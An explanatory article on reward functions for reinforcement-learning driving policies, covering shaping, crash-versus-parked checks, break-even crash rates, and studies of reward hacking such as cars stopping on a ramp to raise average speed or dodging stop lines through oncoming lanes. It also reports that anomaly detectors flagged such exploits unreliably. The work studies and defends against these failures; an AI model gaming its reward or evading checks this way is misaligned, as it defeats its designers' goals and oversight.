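Reward shaping is extra reward for behaviour that designers think will help learning, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Designers are tempted to use it because the result of a drive comes at the end, and training then has to work out which of several thousand actions led to it. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Some rewarded overtaking, while others penalised changing lanes or turning the steering wheel.

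These habits are usually good and occasionally wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from someone stumbling along the kerb. Shaping can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose a car earns 100 points for arriving and 0.01 points for each tenth of a second in the middle of the lane. A ten-minute trip then earns 160 points, and the same trip at half speed earns 220.

Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the shaping separate from the true reward and using a form with a mathematical guarantee. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the best-known one, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state looks, and pays the car the change in potential at each step:

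F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In an example with γ = 1, the potential is the number of kilometres covered on a 10 km trip, and it resets to zero when the drive ends, however it ends. The car earns a point for every kilometre. If it crashes halfway, it loses the 5 points it has earned, because the potential falls from 5 to 0. A car that arrives earns 10 points and loses 10, and a parked car gets nothing. The shaping therefore adds zero to the total reward in all three cases and cannot change their ranking.

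The same happens with any potential. When we add up the payments, each potential from the middle of the drive is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The last is zero, and the first is the same for every policy that starts from the same place. With γ below 1, the discounted payments cancel in the same way. The best policy under the true reward is therefore still the best with shaping, but training now gets a hint at every step. Driving in a circle earns no net shaping reward, because the car returns to the potential it started with. Shaping doesn't fix a bad true reward.

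The final deduction is easy to leave out. Without it, the car that crashed would keep 5 points for getting halfway and outscore the parked one.

None of the eight shaped functions that Knox and colleagues examined in detail came with a separate statement of the true reward or any such guarantee. Newer papers suggest that shaping is still common, though they are examples rather than a new survey. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers and lists sparse rewards, the usual reason for shaping, among the field's persistent problems. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre. So does *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), which trains cars by letting many copies of one policy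 drive among each other on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote 200 reward functions for a racing game, and a reward for staying near the centre line was among the ten most common components.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to rewarding results. It cites Knox and colleagues and criticises rewards that add up many shaped terms. Its own reward gives points only for the percentage of the route completed, with 100 for the full route, and a multiplier reduces them when the car strays from the centre of the lane.

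### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the crash halfway with the car that never moved. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision. Of the ten papers they studied closely, nine allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine functions gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven came from a paper on a racing video game, where road safety is hardly the point.)

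One of the seven functions appeared in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that researchers still use widely. The function gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 points and a parked car scores none.

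Jaeger and colleagues' reward fails the same check. A collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point, so a crash halfway scores about 49 points, while staying parked scores 0. The reward does follow their design principle that the highest possible score goes to a car that completes its route without a collision, but a car in traffic can't always be sure of such a drive. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane with half the route left, and the only way past leads round a blind bend. Passing could add 50 points and a crash would deduct 1, so passing has a higher expected score than waiting indefinitely unless the chance of a crash is above 98%.

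The team also built a version for nuPlan, a simulator that replays 15-second scenes from real traffic. In early tests there, policies drove aggressively to make short-term progress, so the team gave 60 of the 100 points for lasting until the end of the scene. A parked car now earns 60 points and a car that crashes halfway through earns about 50, so the function passes the check.

Checkers should also compare other pairs of outcomes. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for leaving the road. A car that swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a cyclist therefore receives the same penalty as one that hits the cyclist.

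### How many crashes the numbers allow

A function can pass the ranking check and still allow appalling driving. The third check measures this with an indifference point, the share p of completed trips at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

A reward function might give 100 points for a 10 km trip and deduct 250 for a crash. A crash halfway then earns 50 − 250 = −200, and staying parked earns 0. If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving and parking score the same on average when p = 200/300, or two completed trips per crash. The car covers 20 km on the two completed trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so driving breaks even at one crash per 25 km, and any car that crashes less often scores better than a parked one.

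When reward builds up evenly with distance and parking earns nothing, the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre gives the number of kilometres per crash at which driving breaks even with parking. Here that is 250/10 = 25 kilometres. To break even at one crash per million kilometres, the penalty has to be 10 million points, or 100,000 times the value of the trip, which is more than most people would choose by instinct.

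The table below applies the method to six reward functions. Knox and colleagues worked out the first three. The other three are calculated from the published terms, ignoring small deductions and lane-keeping rewards. The row for Sisask and colleagues uses a speed of 50 km/h, a trip of eight waypoints and their strictest collision setting.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip | Breaks even at one crash per |
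|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA paper, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | No limit |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | No limit |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.76 of a trip |
| Sisask and colleagues | −1.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.66 km |

(For the crowd paper, Knox and colleagues print a crash score of −515.71, which omits the effect of speed on the penalty. The corrected −2,342 is the figure that produces their result of 1.02 km.)

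That result was the most demanding of the nine. Knox and colleagues compared it with a rough estimate of how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash when drunk, and found that the function would still reward a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. The newer functions in the table are no stricter. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a completed trip earns 25 points, so on the final rewards alone the function breaks even at five collisions with pedestrians for every three completed trips. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a separate limit on risk, so this reward may be only part of that system's objective.

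The break-even rate shows how much crashing the reward for progress can offset. A developer who picks the best of several imperfect policies by their return relies on that tradeoff. The rate doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because a car can get more reward by crashing less, and training pushes it in that direction.

### Would a heavy penalty teach the car to stay parked?

Jaeger and colleagues use a small crash penalty because a large one may train the car never to move. A policy that is just starting to learn crashes all the time. With a penalty of 250 in the example above, it scores higher by staying parked until it can complete two trips in three. With a penalty of 10 million, it has to complete all but about one in 100,000 before driving scores higher.

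Knox and colleagues reply that how strongly a penalty deters depends on how well the car already drives. A penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving is far too low for a competent driver, so it can't stay low permanently. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty in stages. In the example, a penalty of 20 leaves 30 points for a crash halfway, so even a car that crashes there on every trip gains by driving. Once the car completes nine trips in ten, the penalty can rise to nearly 950 before parking becomes the better choice. The low early penalties are temporary shaping, and the last stage of training uses the true penalty.

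This is a good argument, but Knox and colleagues left testing it to later work. It is probably stronger now, because developers usually begin with imitation. A car can also learn to stay parked for reasons other than heavy penalties. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older system with a shaped reward, using larger batches of experience for each update. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, because on many routes the car stood still and collected points for its position and heading. With their own reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

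A harder problem appears once the car rarely crashes. If it crashes on one trip in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 simulated trips will contain no crash 99% of the time, and even a penalty of 10 million then has no effect on the update. Developers therefore have to fill the simulator with dangerous situations as well as raise the penalty. If they ranked collisions above progress, as a rulebook does, they wouldn't have to choose the size of the penalty, but they would still need those situations.

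### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

A checker can also find a loophole in Roach's reward function on paper. The function rewards the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. In CARLA, lights are red for long periods and green for short ones. Suppose the car earns a point per second for matching the target, and a light is red for 50 seconds of each minute. A car that stays at the line collects at least 50 points a minute forever, with no risk of a collision. Roach did learn to wait at green lights early in training, and some finished policies still slowed down as they approached one. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by making the total reward finite, and it is useful to check any reward function for this property.

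Other loopholes depend on how the simulator represents the road. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but their stop lines covered only the lane entering the junction. The cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed. A sketch of the junction might have revealed the gap, though many exploits become apparent only in training.

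The fifth check is to compare the reward function with a list of outcomes like the shuttle operator's. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers whose rewards left out comfort, and many whose rewards deducted the same amount for any collision, whether the car scraped a bollard at walking pace or hit a pedestrian at speed. They also repeated the warning about crashes and parked cars, and called for a standard framework for validating rewards.

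A reward function can omit a traffic rule deliberately. Sisask and colleagues' map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and they chose not to penalise crossing these lines because yield signs are far more common in Tartu. They then tested the policy in the CARLA simulator and watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, no other vehicle required the car to wait. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it drove on and caused a dangerous situation. An operator whose limits include a full stop at stop signs would count all 117 as failures.

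Double counting is harder to spot. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* uses a reward function with one term for distance covered along the lane and another for speed. But speed added up over time is distance, so both terms reward much the same thing. If the speed term is the larger one, a developer who halves the distance term to make the car less hasty will leave most of its incentive to hurry in place. Knox and colleagues' own example is a function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which penalises a dented wing twice.

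### How the developers chose the numbers

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had picked terms and weights, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the numbers until they liked the result. Researchers still tune rewards this way. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 2 points for respecting the rules and deducts 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations. Its authors chose these values "after empirical fine-tuning".

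Such numbers suit the learning method, roads and length of training that the developers happened to use. If they stop adjusting when the car drives well after a day of training, nobody knows what it will do after a month. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Developers may tune shaping that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when a car's behaviour shows that they had misunderstood which outcomes matter. A checker can therefore ask for a record of each change and the reason for it; that the car kept stopping, for example, is a bad reason to halve the crash penalty.

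Only one of the ten papers in the close study fully described its reward, end conditions, discount factor and time step. These details can change the objective substantially, so two teams could publish the same reward formula and train cars that give very different weight to future events. Several of the papers used a discount factor of 0.99, with time steps ranging from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds. At that discount factor, a crash one minute ahead carries 0.2% of its penalty (0.99⁶⁰⁰) if the time step is 0.1 seconds, and 74% (0.99³⁰) if it is 2 seconds.

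Reporting has improved in some recent work. Sisask and colleagues publish every term with its range. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for refining driving policies, defines two rewards separately, one for progress and infractions and a sparser one for safety, and lists their values. Its safety reward penalises a car for dawdling only if a check shows that the path ahead is clear, which reduces the incentive to push into an obstacle. Separate definitions make the first check easier, but they don't provide a guarantee as potential-based shaping does.

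### Money as a common unit

Weights are hard to choose partly because the terms have different units, and nobody knows offhand how many metres of progress a hard brake is worth. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the return becomes the change in expected net profit for everyone affected by the drive. The terms can then be added without weights, and people can argue about each price separately.

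Some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a manoeuvre that saves 30 seconds is worth about 17 cents. At the Department's valuation, the manoeuvre is justified only if it adds less than one chance in 70 million of killing someone. An operator can decide whether to accept that trade, whereas a weight of 0.05 gives it no basis for deciding.

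Other outcomes are hard to assign a value to. A function that rewards progress by distance gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues point out that the right value depends on the errand, since a failed trip does more harm to someone collecting urgent medicine than to someone buying a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information. For comfort, they suggest tracking whether passengers book again, because surveys are unreliable and a nuisance.

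Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Putting a price on violations also treats permission to break the law as something that can be bought. If the expected fine for rolling through a stop sign is lower than the value of the seconds saved, the function scores rolling through higher than stopping. And willingness to pay rises with income, so a rich passenger's minute could outweigh a greater inconvenience to a poor pedestrian.

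The indifference calculation shows a more basic limit. Suppose each kilometre brings a net benefit of $1 to everyone concerned, before counting deaths. At $11.6 million per life, the function breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. The standard that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discussed, one death per billion hours, is about one per 48 billion km, some 4,000 times stricter. An operator who wants that standard has to impose it as a limit or use a far higher price than the official one. Money is a sensible unit for outcomes the operator is willing to trade, such as delay, energy and wear, provided that the accounts include costs to people outside the car. Otherwise, the function counts a pedestrian's injury only as the compensation the operator expects to pay.

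## Training against the objective and looking for exploits

Training tries out millions of drives and reinforces whatever scores well, including manoeuvres that nobody imagined. A reward function can therefore pass a paper check, which covers only a handful of imagined drives, and still produce bad driving once a capable policy has trained on it for long enough. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. To find it before vehicles carry passengers, developers have to train a policy against the reward in a simulator and compare the results with outcomes that the reward leaves out.

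### The car that would not merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example on a simulated highway. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The others are automated cars joining from an on-ramp, and a trained policy sets their acceleration. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars, which seems similar.

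Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room for them, so the average speed rose. The average journey time rose too, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

Suppose ten cars each have to travel 600 metres. If they all merge and drive at 20 m/s, their average speed is 20 m/s and each journey takes 30 seconds. If one car parks on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 30 m/s, and the average speed of all ten is 27 m/s. Those nine journeys take 20 seconds each, but the tenth never ends. Even if we count it as five minutes, the average journey takes 48 seconds.

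Someone checking the reward on paper with the same speeds would have approved it if they had considered only the simplest merge, with one car on the highway and one on the ramp. In that case merging gives an average of 20 m/s and parking gives 15, so the reward ranks the two correctly. With three cars in total they tie, and with four or more parking scores higher.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

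Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, four for traffic and the rest for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Some rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights. Others replaced the goal with a related measure, such as speed instead of journey time, or measured only part of the road. In five of the nine cases, larger neural networks did worse on the true goal.

The change was abrupt in four of those five cases, three of them in traffic. Networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones behaved in a qualitatively different way, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of the drop.

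Training time and the precision of control also mattered. In the video game, longer training improved both the proxy and the true reward at first, but then the true reward fell. In the traffic experiment, the researchers rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy about the same but made the true reward worse. A supplier who uses a bigger network, trains for longer or gives the policy finer control of acceleration may therefore change the system's behaviour even if the reward formula stays the same.

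These networks were tiny. The one used as the example of acceptable driving in the average-speed task had a single hidden layer of four units. We therefore can't use the sizes at which their behaviour changed to estimate where a modern driving model's might. Four of the nine flawed rewards also did no damage. The experiment is a good reason to test at several sizes, but we can't use it to predict what those tests will find.

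### What to log and which drives to watch

The basic precaution is to run the current policy through a fixed set of scenes at regular intervals during training and log its reward. The developer separately logs outcomes that the operator cares about but the reward leaves out. For the highway, these could be the average journey time, the longest journey and the number of cars that never arrive. If the reward rises while one of these gets worse, someone should look at the drives before training continues.

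The developer then repeats the training with several network sizes and training lengths. At least one run should use a larger network and longer training than the version intended for the road. This is expensive, but if behaviour changes just above the present size, the next upgrade could bring that change.

Someone also has to watch the highest-scoring drives, because an exploit that earns a lot of reward will show up among them. If an exploit occurs in one drive out of 200, a reviewer who watches 20 drives at random will miss it about 90% of the time.

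Checking only whether the proxy and the true goal usually rise and fall together can miss exploits. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per policy and found it was strong and positive in most cases, including some where the policy went on to exploit the proxy.

Automatic detection was also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flagged policies whose actions differed from those of a trusted policy, which people had judged acceptable. They measured how often each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. For the cars on the ramp, two detectors scored 53% and 55%, and the third scored 71%.

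### Benchmarks used as rewards

Developers increasingly train planners on the scores that researchers use to compare them. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, gives each four-second plan a score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort (with weights of 5, 5 and 2), multiplied by penalties for at-fault collisions and for leaving the road. A plan with 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92.

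The original version of this score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took plans that followed the road and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes. They kept 42 pairs in which both the original and shifted plans avoided at-fault collisions and stayed on the road. The shifted plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the average score changed by only 0.00002.

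They then compared released planners before and after training on such scores. Higher values are better in the first two columns of results, and lower values are better for jitter, which measures how much the planned heading wobbles.

| Planner | Benchmark score | Correct direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
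| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

NoRD improved on all three measures, so training on a flawed score doesn't have to make driving worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower level and had more room to improve. NoRD may also have benefited from picking its plans from a fixed set derived from human driving, which gives it fewer wobbly plans to choose from.

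The jitter had little effect on the score for two reasons. Comfort is scored pass or fail, and plans failed in only 0.14% of cases. The simulator also steers the car along each plan with its own controller, which smooths out much of the jitter before scoring. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed at least 70% of the jitter and changed the average score by less than 0.01. A real car has a different controller, which might smooth out less of the jitter.

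Training can also go wrong partway through, even when the score would rank the finished policies sensibly. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, trained a planner called AutoDrive-P³ on the NAVSIM score. Progress is the easiest term to raise, so the planner first became more aggressive. Collisions and departures from the road increased so much that the total score fell below its starting point, and safety began to recover only later.

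Ye and colleagues use this by optimising the planner for progress first. In a second stage, any unsafe plan receives no reward, and a safe one receives a higher reward for ending close to where the human driver did. They report that this restores safety, and ReCogDrive's safety scores did improve over its original training. AutoDrive-P³'s overall score rose from 90.2 to 91.8 out of 100, but only because progress rose from 83.7 to 88.9. Its collision score fell from 98.9 to 98.6, and its scores for staying on the road and for time to collision also fell. An operator who prioritises avoiding collisions over progress would have to reject the higher-scoring version.

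### Two gaps in a human rating

Rewards based on human judgement have loopholes too. The rater feedback score compares a planner's path with up to three paths that Waymo's raters have marked. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a team from the carmaker Li Auto and two universities identified two ways for a policy to exploit this score in training.

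One gap in the score is that it checks the car's position only at three and five seconds. Suppose a good path reaches 30 metres at three seconds and 50 metres at five. A car moving at a steady 10 m/s would be at 40 metres after four seconds. A plan that puts it at 47 metres gets the same score, though the car would have to travel at 17 m/s for one second and 3 m/s for the next. The team closed this gap in training by checking the position every second.

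The other is that the score takes the best match among the rated paths, so a policy can specialise in whichever well-marked path is easiest to copy. Lu and colleagues replaced the best match with a weighted sum, in which each path's weight depends only on the raters' marks:

score = Σ wₚ × yₚ × dₚ, where wₚ = e^(τyₚ) / Σ e^(τy_q)

Here yₚ is the mark for rated path p, dₚ falls from 1 towards 0 as the planned path gets further from p, and τ controls how much extra weight the highest marks get. If two paths have marks of 8 and 6 and τ is 0.5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A planned path that copies the first scores about 5.8 and one that copies the second scores about 1.6, assuming that neither gets credit for resembling the other.

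The new formula also needs to be checked on paper. Suppose one path passes an obstacle on the left, another passes it on the right, and both have a mark of 8. Copying either one earns 4. A path down the middle that gets 60% credit for its closeness to each would earn 4.8, but it would hit the obstacle. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly the credit falls with distance.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and held back 100, on which the standard score rose from 7.70 to 8.21. This gain can't be attributed to the new reward alone, because the team also made the policy try a wider range of manoeuvres. They also used the held-back scenes to choose which version of the policy to report, which probably inflated the score slightly.

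Their comparison with other planners shows why held-back scenes are necessary. One planner, Curious-VLA, gained 1.33 points on the full set of scenes, most of which it had trained on, but only 0.15 on the held-back ones.

### Scoring the plan or the drive

In these benchmarks a planner proposes several seconds of driving and receives a score for the whole plan, but on the road a car follows only the first fraction of a second before planning again. *Beyond the Benchmark* examines how this difference affects training. The engineers adapted SimWAM, a released planner, to a new car and city using a single recorded drive of 13.2 km. They tested it on 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there in open-loop testing. In the closed-loop test, a video model generated what the camera would see as the car moved.

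| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of the local drive | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then HA-RL | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Human-anchored reinforcement learning (HA-RL) is the engineers' own method. Their headline result, a rise in success from 82.2% to 95.2%, compares the planner as released with one trained using both imitation and HA-RL. The last three rows give a better comparison of rewards because they all start from the imitation planner, which had a success rate of 84.4%. Rewarding the whole plan lowered success by about 6 points, and HA-RL raised it by about 11.

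The whole-plan reward failed because it did not remove the speed offset mentioned earlier, which made each plan begin about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. To see whether the reward penalised this, the engineers took recorded human paths from 300 frames and made only the first segment 1 m/s faster. The average score changed by less than 0.001. But the offset accumulates, because the car plans again every 0.53 seconds, each time from the higher speed. Adding 0.7 m/s each time, a car that started at 10 m/s would be doing nearly 15 m/s after seven plans if nothing slowed it down.

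HA-RL lets this error build up during training so that the reward can penalise it. The training program carries out the first segment of a plan, uses the car's new position and speed to start the next plan, and scores the resulting drive. It reuses the recorded camera images, which are close enough for a few seconds and cut the time per simulated drive from 17 seconds to 0.9. It also gives more reward when the initial change of speed is close to human drivers'.

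This last part, the human anchor, made little difference to safety. Scoring the executed drive without it already gave 94.4%, and adding it gained 0.8 points. These figures are averages of three training runs over 90 events, so the gain amounts to about two events out of 270.

The whole-plan reward did damage in the earlier experiment, but when the engineers repeated it with 180 events from NAVSIM, the reward raised success from 88.3% to 89.6%. HA-RL reached 90.9% on the same events. A checker can't tell from the open-loop score whether the whole-plan reward will help or do damage. In two comparisons on the 90 local events, the engineers looked at cases where one policy succeeded and the other failed. The whole-plan score favoured the successful policy in 43% and 49% of these cases, no better than chance, while the score for the executed drive favoured it in 73% and 69%.

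### Staying close to a known driver

Finding exploits one at a time is slow, and nobody knows when the list is complete. Another approach is to keep the policy close to driving that people already understand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases both a definition of reward hacking and a remedy for it on this idea.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human-like driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed on the highway fits this definition because higher speeds go with shorter journey times in human-like traffic, but the policy that parks on the ramp does far worse than human-like drivers.

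Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the two rewards in this same merge. The findings don't contradict each other, because whether speed is a good proxy depends on whose driving one measures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over whole runs of policies at the start and end of training, rather than moment by moment in human-like traffic.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward over the base policy:

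true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies spend their time. To calculate it, we divide the new policy's share of time on each situation-action pair by the base policy's share, average these ratios over the new policy's driving, and subtract 1.

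Suppose human-like cars spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp. A policy that raises this to 2% and otherwise drives the same way has a χ² of 0.01, while one that raises it to 50% has a χ² of about 24. If r is 0.8, the theorem guarantees that the first policy beats human-like driving once its proxy gain exceeds 0.06 standard deviations. The second policy needs a gain of nearly 3 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

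Training can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty that grows with χ². Developers more often penalise differences in actions, as they do with language models, and Lu and colleagues used a penalty of this general kind. But small differences in actions can add up. A stopped car with a 90% chance of staying stopped at each step waits ten steps on average, while one with a 99% chance waits a hundred. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer to penalise differences in the situations the car ends up in.

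They tested this on the highway merge with average speed as the proxy. The true reward is negative because it counts journey time.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on speed, penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on speed, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

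Without a penalty, the policy did 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the best penalty, it closed 84% of the gap between human-like driving and a policy trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty performed fairly similarly here, but the penalty on situations had a clearer advantage in the insulin task. One other variant had a good median result but varied so much that at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

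The results are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they needed the true reward to identify. An operator would instead have to choose the strength with the help of independently logged outcomes. The base policy also matters, because a penalty that keeps a car's behaviour close to that of drivers who roll through stop signs will tend to preserve that habit.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

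If testing exposes an exploit, the developer can change the reward itself, but changes made by hand can open new loopholes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the process. Their method keeps the original reward and learns a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

The developer trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its drives with those of a reference policy. A person picks the better drive in each pair. The developer then fits the correction to these choices, trains a new policy, and repeats the cycle.

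In the ten-car example, the original reward gives 27 to the run with the parked car and 20 to the run where everyone merges. Under the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences, a person would choose the merging run less than once in a thousand times. If people consistently choose it, the correction has to change the scores. Subtracting 8 points from the parked-car run lowers its score to 19 and raises the predicted share choosing the merging run to 73%.

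Adding 8 points to the merging run would have had the same effect on this pair, but the method is biased toward lowering the score of the worse drive because the researchers assume that a flawed reward usually errs by overrating something bad. They also keep the correction close to zero on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. They weaken both biases over time in case the assumption is wrong.

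The method matched or beat every alternative in four test problems, including the highway merge, and usually needed fewer comparisons. The evidence was weakest for the merge, where its advantage was not statistically significant. A program, rather than people, generated the choices from the true reward, with some random errors. Real reviewers would have to compare whole simulated runs and might not notice one stationary car among dozens of moving ones.

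The reference policy doesn't have to drive well, unlike the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It has to provide a useful contrast, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method still worked when the reference was an untrained network. An operator should still want a trusted reference, because the researchers prove that the trained policy, once it stops changing, will be at least as good as the reference. That guarantee is of little use if the reference drives badly, and the proof assumes choices without errors.

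A repaired reward also needs the same tests as the original. When the researchers trained new policies on repaired rewards for longer than before, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

### What a simulator leaves out

Simulated road users don't behave like people. In the 90 events, they follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the car pulls out in front of a recorded driver, that driver won't brake, so the simulator may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. Recorded drivers won't be startled into swerving either. The drivers in the highway simulation react only according to their formula. A policy can learn to rely on these patterns, for example by cutting in because the car behind always makes room.

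Four-second events are also too short to reveal slow problems, such as a car holding up a junction for a minute or missing its exit. With only 90 events, a policy that fails one event in 30 still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Because the engineers chose many of these events for their difficulty, the results don't convert into crashes per kilometre.

Some of the gap between simulator and road is measurable. *Beyond the Benchmark* replayed the human driver's path in its simulator, and that path completed all 90 events. It also compared the planner's responses to real and generated images, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99% of frames. This is reassuring about the images, but it doesn't show how a pedestrian would respond to the car.

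Behaviour can also depend on how the car carries out a plan. Zhu and colleagues found that some gains from training turned into losses when they changed only the way the simulator moved the car. A developer can repeat the tests with different controllers, delays and models of other drivers, and should distrust an improvement that appears in only one version. To see how real people behave around the car, the developer needs supervised road tests that log the same independent outcomes.

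## Inferring the objective from driving behaviour

An outsider who can't read a vehicle's reward function can still watch the vehicle drive. When the vehicle has to give up one thing to get another, its choice is evidence of how it weighs the two. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such choices to estimate a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and learning behaviour from it.

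*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a cost function from the best way of controlling a system. Economists asked similar questions about people's preferences in the 1970s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the earliest machine-learning treatments of the problem in 2000.

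### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It should leave 1.5 metres when it passes, but oncoming traffic leaves room for only 1 metre. The car can wait for a gap in the traffic, or it can pass at once and intrude 0.5 metres into the cyclist's clearance. Assume that it picks the option with the lower cost, where

cost = a × seconds of delay + b × metres of intrusion

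Suppose a car's objective penalises each second of delay by a and each metre of lost clearance by b, and passing at once would lose 0.5 metres of clearance. A tester arranges the oncoming traffic so that a gap appears after 8 seconds, and the car waits. Waiting must have had the lower penalty, so 8a < 0.5b, and b/a is more than 16. In another run the gap would appear after 20 seconds, and the car passes at once. Then 0.5b < 20a, and b/a is less than 40. The car therefore treats losing a metre of clearance as equivalent to between 16 and 40 seconds of delay.

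The tester learns only the ratio of a to b, because a car with a = 1 and b = 30 makes the same choices as one with a = 10 and b = 300.

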